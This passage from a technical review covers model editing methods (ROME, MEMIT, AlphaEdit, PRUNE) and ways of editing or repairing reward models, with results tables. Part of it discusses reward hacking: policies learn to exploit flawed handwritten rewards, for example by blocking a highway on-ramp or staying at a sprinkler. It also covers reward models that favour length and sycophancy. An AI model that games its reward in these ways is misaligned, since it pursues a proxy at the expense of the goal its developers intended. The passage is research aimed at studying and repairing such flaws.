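k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

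This overlap determines how much the edit changes other facts. Suppose C is the identity matrix, the edited fact's key k* is (1, 0), and another fact's key is (0.6, 0.8). The edit then moves the other fact's value 60% as far as the edited fact's value. In a real model, C shifts the update away from directions that are common among ordinary keys, but some overlap usually remains.

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It minimizes

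‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, K₀ and V₀ hold those to preserve, and λ sets how much preservation counts. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so K₀ usually comes from a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. MEND takes another approach and trains a second network to convert the fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a weight change.

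### Success, generalization and locality

Researchers often test editing methods on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that the model can't have learned already. Success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalization is the same share for paraphrased questions. Locality, also called specificity, is measured on facts that the edit should not affect, typically those with the same relation but a different subject. It is the share of these facts for which the right answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer. Some studies use stricter versions that require the right answer to be the most probable.

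A fall in the CounterFact version of locality gives a minimum for the number of negative flips, as does a fall in a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs. A ruined model ranks answers more or less at random and scores about 50% on all three measures, so a success rate near 50% can mean that the model is ruined.

### The collapses of 2024

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME edits from CounterFact one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model. A single edit ruined GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) in 77 cases, GPT-J (6 billion) in 85 and Llama 2 (7 billion) in 21. The worst edit to GPT-J cut its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, from 75.4% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61.4% to zero.

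The ruinous edits involved 107 different facts. When the researchers applied all 107 in sequence, nearly every combination of model and editing method collapsed within 60 edits. MEMIT did not ruin GPT-2 XL, but only 23 of its 107 edits worked. A sequence of 107 ordinary ROME edits left Llama 2 almost unharmed, with its PIQA score falling from 78.5% to 78.0%. An average over randomly chosen edits could easily have hidden the problem.

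Locality scores could also miss damage to a model's general performance, since a few questions about unrelated facts are a poor substitute for a broad test. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect locality score, but its accuracy on PIQA fell from 70.8% to 54.6%. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and scored zero on locality, while accuracy on PIQA stayed at 70.8%. Yang and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which rises when a model gives ordinary human text a low probability. Perplexity tracked general performance well and takes much less time to measure than a full set of benchmarks.

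Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied more gradual damage in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including summarization and school mathematics. As ROME edits accumulated, scores fluctuated and drifted down. A method that alters individual neurons did much more damage. A single edit changed less than 1% of Llama 1's parameters but reduced its scores to nearly zero on every task.

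Part of ROME's collapse turned out to be a programming error. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several copies of the prompt with random text in front. Gupta and colleagues found that the code used this averaged key k* in some places and the key of the plain prompt, k°, in others:

Δ = (v* − Wk°) · k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k°).

The correct denominator is always positive, but this one can come close to zero when the two keys point in different directions. For example, if C is the identity, k* is (1, 0) and k° is (0.01, 1), then the denominator is 0.01 instead of 1, so the update is about 100 times too large. This may explain why the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J mostly concerned single common words at the start of the prompt, since text before such a word changes its position.

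The table shows the effect of the correction on GPT-J, using the same 5,000 CounterFact edits throughout.

| Code and type of test | Success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, each edit on a fresh model | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Corrected, each edit on a fresh model | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original, all edits in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected, all edits in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

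Fixing the code error prevented the sudden collapse, and the model retained nearly all of the new facts. Locality still declined gradually, ending 21 points lower after the sequence of edits than after separate edits.

### Limiting the size of the accumulated change

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the sum of all the updates in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its main directions. In Llama 2, the largest singular value of ROME's accumulated update grew from 15.6 after 100 edits to 57.6 after 200. For MEMIT it jumped from 23.4 to 935. Their method, PRUNE, leaves a singular value s alone unless it exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, m. In that case it replaces s with

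m + log(s) − log(m).

With base-10 logarithms and m = 10, PRUNE shrinks a singular value of 1,000 to 12. The base is adjustable and controls how strongly the large values shrink.

After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's scores on general tasks had dropped almost to zero, while with PRUNE they stayed close to the original. But PRUNE sometimes allowed only a few more edits. MEND did serious damage after 10 edits without PRUNE and after about 20 with it. PRUNE limits the size of the total change without regard to which facts the remaining change affects.

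*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shrinks each edit before adding it. The method scores each entry of the new value vector by multiplying it by the gradient of the editing loss. It then sets the low-scoring entries to zero and retrains the others with a penalty on their size. On GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, this preserved over 70% of general abilities, though performance still declined after many edits.

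The same researchers compared how much editing and fine-tuning change the weights of GPT-2 XL. Over a sequence of edits, ROME increased the sum of the absolute weights in the edited matrix by 317%, and MEMIT by 61%. Ordinary fine-tuning changed this sum by at most 0.27% in the layers they checked. Edits confined to one matrix can therefore change that matrix much more than fine-tuning the whole model does.

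### Null-space projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter constraint in *AlphaEdit*. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the protected keys, and let P be a projection that removes every direction these keys use, so that PK = 0. The editor adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. Then

(W + ΔP)K = WK + Δ(PK) = WK.

Every protected key returns exactly its old value, however large Δ is, because the output of a single matrix is linear in its weights. Gradient projection gives only approximate protection.

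If keys have two entries and every protected key is a multiple of (1, 0), then P sets the first entry of any key to zero and keeps the second.

| New key | After projection | Size of the change needed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 1.25 |
| (1, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) | 100 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | No change works |

The last key lies entirely in the protected space. Since P(3, 0) = (0, 0), no Δ can change its value, so the editor can't teach the model anything new about it. The editor can change the third key's value, but the same update would move the value of an unprotected key such as (0, 1) 100 times as far. AlphaEdit therefore also penalizes large updates. It penalizes changes to facts from earlier edits as well.

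If the protected keys include both (1, 0) and (1, 1), they span the whole plane, so P is zero and no edit is possible. The same is usually true in real models, because a large sample of keys uses every direction at least a little. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the protected keys use it only slightly, which it defines as an eigenvalue of KKᵀ below 0.01.

This makes editing possible but gives up the exact guarantee. Suppose the protected keys are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Their less-used direction has an eigenvalue of about 0.005, so AlphaEdit treats that direction as free. If an edit moves the value of a unit-length key pointing in that direction by one unit, it moves the two protected values by about 0.05 units each, in opposite directions. Twenty such edits with the same sign would move each protected value by about one unit.

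Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Method | Success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEND | 63.2% | 61.2% | 45.4% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| PRUNE | 68.3% | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

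AlphaEdit was far better than the other methods, and Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits. But locality fell by 21.6 points, so negative flips must make up at least 21.6% of all comparisons, or 24% of those the unedited model got right. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and CounterFact tests locality on facts closely related to the edited ones. The keys for these related facts probably overlap with the new keys.

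### Longer sequences and harder tests

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced these three scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then continued to 10,000 edits.

| Number of edits | Llama 3, success | Llama 3, locality | GPT-J, success | GPT-J, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
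| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, both models scored about as well as a coin flip. GPT-J's score then recovered over the next 5,000 edits, which is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact of the evaluation. The evidence of damage to Llama 3 is stronger because its scores also fell on other tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound alarming, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. This drop was a side effect, since all the edits concerned facts.

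*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also found that Llama 3's general abilities collapsed over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, as the main directions of the edited matrix gradually rotated away from their original positions.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. After 2,000 edits, the success rate was 99.8% for Qwen2.5 but only 45.3% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the feed-forward network before passing it on, which probably breaks the assumption that a change to the value carries through unaltered. The failed edits still did harm, lowering Gemma 2's locality from 86.1% to 55.2%.

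In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured the leak directly, as the total change in the protected keys' values. It grew throughout 2,000 edits to Llama 3 and was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no projection. Their remedy combines the projection with MEMIT's preservation penalty and recalculates P every 1,000 edits so that it covers earlier edits too. They report that BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits, by which point existing methods had typically failed.

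The choice of protected sample can matter as much as the method. *Moir* (2026) ran AlphaEdit on Qwen3 with two different text samples. The model's scores in school mathematics and programming fell to nearly zero with Wikipedia text but stayed near their original level with the paper's own sample. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 remained stable with either sample, so a sample that protects one model may not protect another.

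Some reported success rates are also too high because of how researchers test. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a common shortcut in which the model receives the question and the correct answer, then predicts each word of the answer from the correct words before it. In real use, the model relies on its own earlier words, so one wrong word can lead to more errors. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower when the model had to generate the answer by itself, and that the weaker methods lost the most. A reward model scores finished text, so this problem would affect tests of the policy but not of the reward model.

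### Correcting a behavior instead of a fact

A fact usually concerns one subject, while a behavior such as asking for clarification is right in some situations and wrong in others. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried to correct models that asked needless questions. Each model received a request, such as to ship Sam's draft, and a list of three items, and could either act or ask one question. Asking was right if the request fitted more than one item. It was needless if the request fitted only one, but four of the five models asked in 84% to 90% of those cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked in 36%.

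The researchers first found the layers where changing the model's internal representation along a single direction turned most needless questions into actions. They then trained two low-rank adaptations on the same corrections, one limited to a band of layers around those layers and one covering all layers. The localized version was still produced by ordinary training, whereas ROME calculates its edit. Both training sets also included replay data, which consisted of the model's own replies from cases it had handled well.

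A run passed if it cut both a simulated supervisor's interventions and overall workload by at least half, lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and dropped no more than five points on a general test.

| Model | Localized training | Training on all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Passed 3 of 3 | Passed 0 of 3, lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Passed 0 of 1, never asked again | Passed 1 of 1 |
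| OLMo 3, 7 billion | Passed 0 of 3, lost 12 to 15 | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | Passed 0 of 3, lost 51 to 92 | Passed 2 of 3, lost 15 in the other |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

Localized training passed in 4 of 13 runs, and training on all layers passed in 9. Most failures were changes in behavior that should have stayed the same. Training on all layers also created a new fault in Qwen2.5. In 9 to 15 of 100 test episodes, the model repeated a question that the user had already answered.

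Experiments with the width of the trained band suggest that localized training can fail because the band has too few layers. Gemma 2 could not learn the correction at all with three layers. With 8 to 12, it learned the crude rule of never asking for clarification. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only with 18 of its 26 layers. Qwen2.5 learned this with 8 of its 36 layers. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which models would suit localized training, and both failed on new models.

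They had more success with a temporary correction that did not change the weights. It acted only when the model's internal state indicated both that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. On Qwen2.5, total failures fell by 74% to 83%, but the model also stopped asking two to four of about 93 legitimate questions. The test was small and artificial, but it supports the idea of deciding explicitly where a correction applies instead of relying on the model to learn the boundary in training.

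### Applying the results to reward models

Null-space projection works for any linear layer, including a reward head. If an edit leaves a layer's output unchanged for every token in a text, the later layers receive the same input and the score can't change. But a reward model scores whole answers, and each token in an answer produces its own key. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a key has 14,336 entries. 48 answers of 300 tokens each produce 14,400 keys, which is enough to fill the whole space if they point in sufficiently different directions, leaving no room for an edit that preserves every output exactly. A developer who edits such a layer will therefore probably have to accept approximate protection, which lets the edit change some of the outputs it was meant to preserve.

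We can only guess how many edits a reward model could take. The limit may well be lower for concepts than for facts, because a concept such as honesty is relevant to a vast range of inputs. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who used ROME to change Llama 2's definitions of general concepts. Performance deteriorated faster than it did with edits to facts. After 100 edits, locality on a strict measure had fallen to 5.7% without PRUNE and 64.1% with it.

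Collapse would also be harder to notice in a reward model, which would still return a plausible-looking number for every answer when a language model would produce gibberish. After each edit, a developer would need a quick check that covers much more than the edited concept, such as accuracy on a broad set of preference pairs.

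## Editing a reward model's final layer within an accuracy budget

A change to a layer deep inside a reward model passes through every later layer before it reaches the score, so its side effects are hard to predict. The reward head comes last, and its formula is simple:

r = w · h + b.

Here h is the vector that represents the prompt and answer, w is a vector of weights, and b is a constant. A developer who changes only w can calculate any answer's new score from its stored h, without rerunning the rest of the model.

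*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits w to make reward models rely less on superficial attributes such as length or confidence. The method reduces a concept's influence rather than adding a new concept, but the mathematics of the side effects is the same. Let C be the direction in h that corresponds to a concept, and let d be the h of the preferred answer minus the h of the other answer. Adding m times C to w changes the gap between the two scores by m(C · d). The edit therefore affects every pair whose answers differ along C, whether m strengthens or weakens the concept.

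Strengthening a concept this way works only if h already represents it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose head adds up many features, most of them inactive in any one answer. A developer can change one feature's weight without affecting the scores of answers in which that feature is inactive. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted substantially on the target data and very little on the original data. This is encouraging, but the ranking within individual pairs can change even when the overall distribution of scores stays the same.

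### From an attribute to an edit

BiasReducer covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learns its edits from a public collection of preference pairs, the source data, in the first four of these steps:

1. Train a small encoder with one output, z, for each attribute. For length, the encoder learns from differences in word count and from answers rewritten to be longer or shorter.
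2. Calculate C, the covariance between h and z. This is the direction in which h tends to move as the attribute increases.
3. Replace w with w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C, where λ is the strength of the edit.
4. Try 12 values of λ from 0.125 to 2. Keep the one that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on held-out source pairs by no more than two percentage points.
5. For a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much its edit would change them. This step doesn't use any preference labels.

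One version, BiasReducer-S, applies only the top-ranked edit. The other, BiasReducer-M, combines up to four and applies the two-point budget to the combined edit.

Multiplying the formula in step 3 by C gives w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). A λ of 0.5 halves the head's weight on direction C, 1 removes it, and 2 reverses it at full strength. On one test, BiasReducer-M used a λ of 1.5 for length, which turns a reward for length into a penalty half as large.

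The size of the score change is proportional to λ, so step 4 always picks the largest λ that fits the budget. A developer who wanted to preserve as much as possible would instead look for the smallest λ that reduced the bias enough.

### Which pairs keep their ranking

If a reward head has w = (1, 1), the attribute direction is C = (0, 1), and λ = 1, then w · C and C · C both equal 1, so the edited head is w′ = (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). The table shows how this edit affects four pairs that the original model ranked correctly.

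| Difference d | Old gap | New gap | λ above which the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.67 |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.67 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |
| (0.7, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0.7 | None |

The first pair keeps its ranking with a smaller gap. The second pair's ranking flips because the preferred answer was ahead only on the attribute. If the attribute is length, the flip could be a mistake, because the longer answer may have included a necessary warning.

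In general, the new gap is

w′ · d = w · d − λ(w · C)(C · d)/(C · C).

If the head gives the attribute some weight to begin with, the gap stays exactly the same only when C · d = 0, meaning that the two answers don't differ along C. Keeping the ranking requires only that the new gap be positive:

w · d > λ(w · C)(C · d)/(C · C).

The old gap has to be larger than the amount the edit removes. For the second pair, the edit removes 0.6, but the old gap is only 0.4.

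Null-space projection could keep the gaps of selected pairs exactly the same but, as with edits to facts, protecting too many pairs would make any edit impossible. The inequality is much easier to satisfy than this exact constraint. A developer can calculate the largest safe λ for each protected pair and use the smallest of these values. One pair with a tiny gap could then prevent almost all of the edit, so it may be better to let a few pairs flip and read them.

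These formulas hold only because nothing comes after the reward head. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) switched off features linked to formatting in the early layers of six reward models, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on pairs where style was misleading. Later layers transform such a change in complicated ways, so a developer would have to run the edited model on every protected pair to find which ones flipped.

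### Results on biased comparisons

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared BiasReducer with two ways of fine-tuning the same models: RRM, which builds extra training pairs from the source data, and training on answers rewritten to change one attribute. The table gives average accuracy across the five models.

| Test | Original | RRM | Training on rewrites | BiasReducer-S | BiasReducer-M |
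|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer-M gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, and both versions of BiasReducer improved every model on every test. Fine-tuning was less consistent. On InternLM2-7B, training on rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 2.5 on Arena-StyleConflict, and RRM lowered it by 1.8 on Arena-StyleConflict. But RRM did better than BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

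These gains show that the edits reduce bias, but they are weak evidence that the edits preserve good judgments. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer always has the plainer style. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a rule that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. An edit against length bias is most likely to cause errors when the longer or more elaborate answer is better, and neither test includes such cases.

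### How an average budget can hide a large loss

The held-out source pairs should include many such cases, so the two-point budget is the main protection for earlier behavior. Liu and colleagues give this limit on accuracy loss in their appendices but don't report how much accuracy each edited model lost on those pairs.

There are 13,172 held-out pairs, so the budget allows a net loss of 263 correct rankings. Suppose 5% of the pairs, or 659, are about honesty. If all 263 losses were among them, accuracy on honesty would fall by 40 points and the edit would still pass. The drop could be larger if the edit also corrected mistakes on other pairs, because the budget limits only the net change. Setting a separate limit for each concept, as in a regression test with grouped pairs, would prevent this.

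Losses of this kind do occur, though the known ones are smaller. An overlapping team had already developed a similar method, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), and tested it on eight reward models. HARVE finds pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed answer above the correct one, such as an answer citing invented court cases. It then removes from w the directions that distinguish those flawed answers from the correct ones. The researchers chose the strength of each edit by weighing gains on the targeted flaws against overall performance on RM-Bench.

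The table shows cases where average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose but accuracy in one subject fell. The two papers report different starting scores for the same GRM-3B model, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Method and reward model | Average accuracy | Accuracy in one subject |
|---|---|---|
| HARVE, GRM-3B | 53.0% to 56.6% | Mathematics, 36.2% to 28.9% |
| HARVE, Skywork-0.6B | 56.9% to 62.0% | Programming, 44.2% to 37.1% |
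| BiasReducer-S, GRM-3B | 48.9% to 53.0% | Safety, 93.7% to 92.4% |
| BiasReducer-M, InternLM2-7B | 58.3% to 63.9% | Mathematics, 66.8% to 65.9% |

In the first row, negative flips must make up at least 7.4% of all the mathematics pairs, or 20% of those that the original model ranked correctly. The losses under BiasReducer are much smaller and may be partly noise. *HARVE* also states that accuracy on flaws the edits did not target improved in all eight models, but its figures show a drop of 0.4 to 1.9 points in three.

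Staying within the budget on source pairs also doesn't guarantee accuracy on other data. *BIASREDUCER* reports a variant that calculates and selects edits from the differences between paired answers instead of from individual answers. With the same two-point budget, this variant lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by 11.3 points. In another experiment, applying the sycophancy edit to every dataset made Mistral-7B slightly worse on all three tests.

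Choosing edits separately for each dataset avoided these losses but creates more versions of the reward model to test. There are 98 ways to choose between one and four of the seven attributes, not counting different strengths. A developer would have to rerun the regression tests for each combination they used, which takes little computation with a linear head because the stored values of h don't change.

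### When good and bad judgments share a direction

Some concepts may be impossible to weaken along one direction without damaging good judgments. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed directions from h just before the reward head. If p is a direction of length 1, then

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h,

so this is the same as editing the head with C = p and λ = 1.

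The approach worked fairly well for length and a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues counted an edit as harmless if they could statistically rule out a loss of five points or more, a looser standard than BiasReducer's budget.

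Sycophancy was much harder to remove. The test added a user's suggested answer to each question and checked whether the reward model favored that answer. The table shows how often one reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, did so before and after the edit.

| Questions | User's suggestion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | Wrong | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Right | 82.6% | 37.2% |
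| GSM8K, school mathematics | Wrong | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Right | 96.3% | 27.6% |

The wrong suggestions were for questions that the reward model could otherwise answer, and the right ones were for questions it would otherwise get wrong. On MMLU, the edit reduced harmful agreement but reduced helpful agreement far more. On GSM8K, it made both worse. Answers that agree with the user differ from those that disagree along the same direction, whether the user is right or wrong. A smaller λ would limit the damage to helpful agreement but leave more of the bias. Separating the two cases requires a correction that depends on whether the user is right.

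### Training policies with the edited reward

An edit can preserve a reward model's rankings but change the gaps between scores that a policy learns from. In one of the three Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the edit for uncertainty shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. None of the three lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Gaps that small could slow the policy's training, as Razin and colleagues found. Some training methods rescale the scores for each prompt, which would offset the shrinkage if all the gaps shrank by the same proportion, but not if their relative sizes changed.

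*BIASREDUCER* reports direct tests of two small chatbots trained with GRPO using either the original Mistral-7B reward model or the version edited by BiasReducer-M. After 80 rounds of training, Claude Sonnet 5 graded their replies to 100 new prompts.

| Chatbot | Reward used in training | Quality, out of 10 | Needlessly long replies | Sycophantic replies | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
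| Qwen3-4B | None yet | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | None yet | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward produced shorter replies from both chatbots without lowering their quality scores. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because the difference for Qwen3-4B is only four replies out of 100. The edit had a similar effect on length in best-of-N selection. When the reward model picked the best of 256 answers from Qwen3-4B, the edit cut the share of needlessly long replies from 65% to 59%, and quality stayed almost the same.

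The quality scores suggest that the edit caused no broad damage, but the researchers did not test the policies separately on concepts such as honesty or safety. Mistral-7B was also a favorable test case, because BiasReducer-M had raised its accuracy in all four subjects of RM-Bench-Hard. The experiments therefore don't show how a policy would behave if an edit improved the reward model's average accuracy but made it worse at mathematics.

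## Keeping the old reward and adding corrections to it

Editing the reward head applies the same change to every answer along one direction, even where the change is wrong. If the change needs to vary from case to case, a developer can freeze the old reward and train an additive correction, g:

r_new = r_old + g.

As with a weighted signal, an old ranking survives as long as the correction g favors the lower-ranked output by less than the gap between the two outputs' old rewards. If g always stays between −c and c, it can't reverse any gap larger than 2c, even on inputs that nobody has tested.

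Cao and colleagues used such a limit for their robots, keeping the learned addition between −1 and 1, so it can change the difference between two steps' rewards by up to 2. But they also rescaled the old reward to a standard deviation of 1. If its values follow a bell curve, about 84% of randomly chosen pairs of steps differ by less than 2, and the addition can reverse their ranking. This helps explain how the addition could cancel a reward that favored the wrong behavior. A smaller limit would preserve more of the old rankings, but the new concept could then change the reward less.

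Keeping a useful old reward also made learning more tolerant of wrong labels. When 10% of the preference labels were wrong, a robot that learned its reward from preferences alone succeeded at pressing a button 16.0% of the time, while one that learned an addition to a rough handwritten reward succeeded 98.8% of the time. With 15% wrong labels, the success rates fell to 2.3% and 46.0%.

### Repairing a flawed reward with preferences

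*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand and penalizes changes that the correction g makes to what this reward already gets right. Handwritten rewards often have loopholes. In one test, the reward is the average speed of highway traffic, and self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp so that merging cars can't slow the others down.

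PBRR works in rounds:

1. Train a policy with the current reward.
2. Sample complete runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Train g from scratch on all the preferences collected so far, and add it to the original reward.

The loss for g has three terms:

L_pref + λ₁ · average over agreed pairs of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ · average over disputed pairs of g(preferred run)².

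A pair is agreed if the original reward ranks its two runs the same way as the label, and disputed otherwise. For a whole run, g is the discounted sum of the corrections to its steps. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

The first term, L_pref, is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second holds g near zero on both runs of every agreed pair. The third penalizes g for fixing a disputed pair by raising a reward. Suppose the label prefers A, but the old reward gives A 5 points and B 8. Raising A by 4 or lowering B by 4 would put A one point ahead. Raising A adds a penalty of 16 before weighting and lowering B adds none, so training favors lowering B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known loopholes come from rewards that overvalue bad behavior.

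The penalty on agreed pairs assumes that if the old reward ranks two runs correctly, its scores for the steps in those runs are also right. This can be false, as in an invented example with three runs:

| Run | True value | Old score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

The old reward correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks A above C. To rank C above A, g has to lower A's reward or raise C's. The second term penalizes lowering A's reward, because A belongs to an agreed pair, and the third penalizes raising C's.

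For this reason, PBRR weakens the penalties as data accumulate. It sets each λ to 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs, which gives 0.1 for 100 pairs and 0.01 for 1,000. Repair can still stop too early, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show with a choice among four options. The first repair leads the policy to a better option than the reference policy's, but the next comparison matches the reward, so g stops changing and the policy never finds the best option.

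The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels that cover every pair of runs the two policies could produce. It does not show whether the new policy keeps what the policy trained on the old reward did well.

The penalty applies only to the total correction for a run, so a correction of +5 on one step and −5 on another incurs almost no penalty. The reward for a different run that contains only one of those steps would still change by 5 points. The penalty also covers only the pairs in the new preference data. To protect older verdicts, a developer could add the protected set to those data, which would extend both L_pref and the penalty to it.

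### Tests on four flawed rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the original reward leads to bad behavior.

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | What the policy learns | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | 1,521 |
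| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Treats tomatoes as watered when the agent is at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

The pandemic task is closest to adding a concept, because the original reward leaves out political cost entirely.

A program labeled all the preferences using the true reward. The preferences provide less independent evidence than their number implies. In the pandemic task, the researchers compared each of 79 runs from one policy with each of 79 from the other, so the 6,241 preferences came from only 158 runs. Asking people for that many judgments would still be expensive.

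After two repairs, PBRR's policies outperformed every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and the method of Cao and colleagues. By the end, PBRR matched or beat all of them in every task. It also beat its reference policy in all four tasks, so it wasn't just imitating that policy.

Cao and colleagues' method did badly on the tomato task because its policy kept walking to the sprinkler. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won their comparisons, so the reward for those tomatoes increased, and the policy never explored the rest of the grid. In Cao and colleagues' own experiments, the starting rewards probably guided the robot closer to its real goal.

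In an ablation that removed the penalties and used L_pref alone, PBRR's policies were less stable and earned less true reward in all four tasks. In the tomato task, this happens because the reference policy's runs are usually preferred at first, even though it waters only three tomatoes. Without the penalties, g adds reward to the steps in those runs, and the next policy copies them.

Removing one penalty at a time reduced performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The penalty on agreed pairs mattered more in the pandemic task, and the penalty on preferred runs mattered more in the insulin task. The evidence that the agreed-pair penalty preserves earlier judgments is also indirect, because the researchers measured the policy's total reward and did not count how many correct rankings g reversed.

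PBRR also repaired rewards that undervalued good behavior, although it needed more preferences to do so in the tomato task. PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance when the starting reward was random. In the insulin task, a repaired reward initially produced a good policy, but much longer training with the same reward produced a worse one. A developer should therefore test a repaired reward with at least as much policy training as the final product will receive.

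### Suppressing reward in small regions

PBRR learns a single correction that can change the reward anywhere. Another approach combines many small patches, each limited to a region where someone has found a fault.

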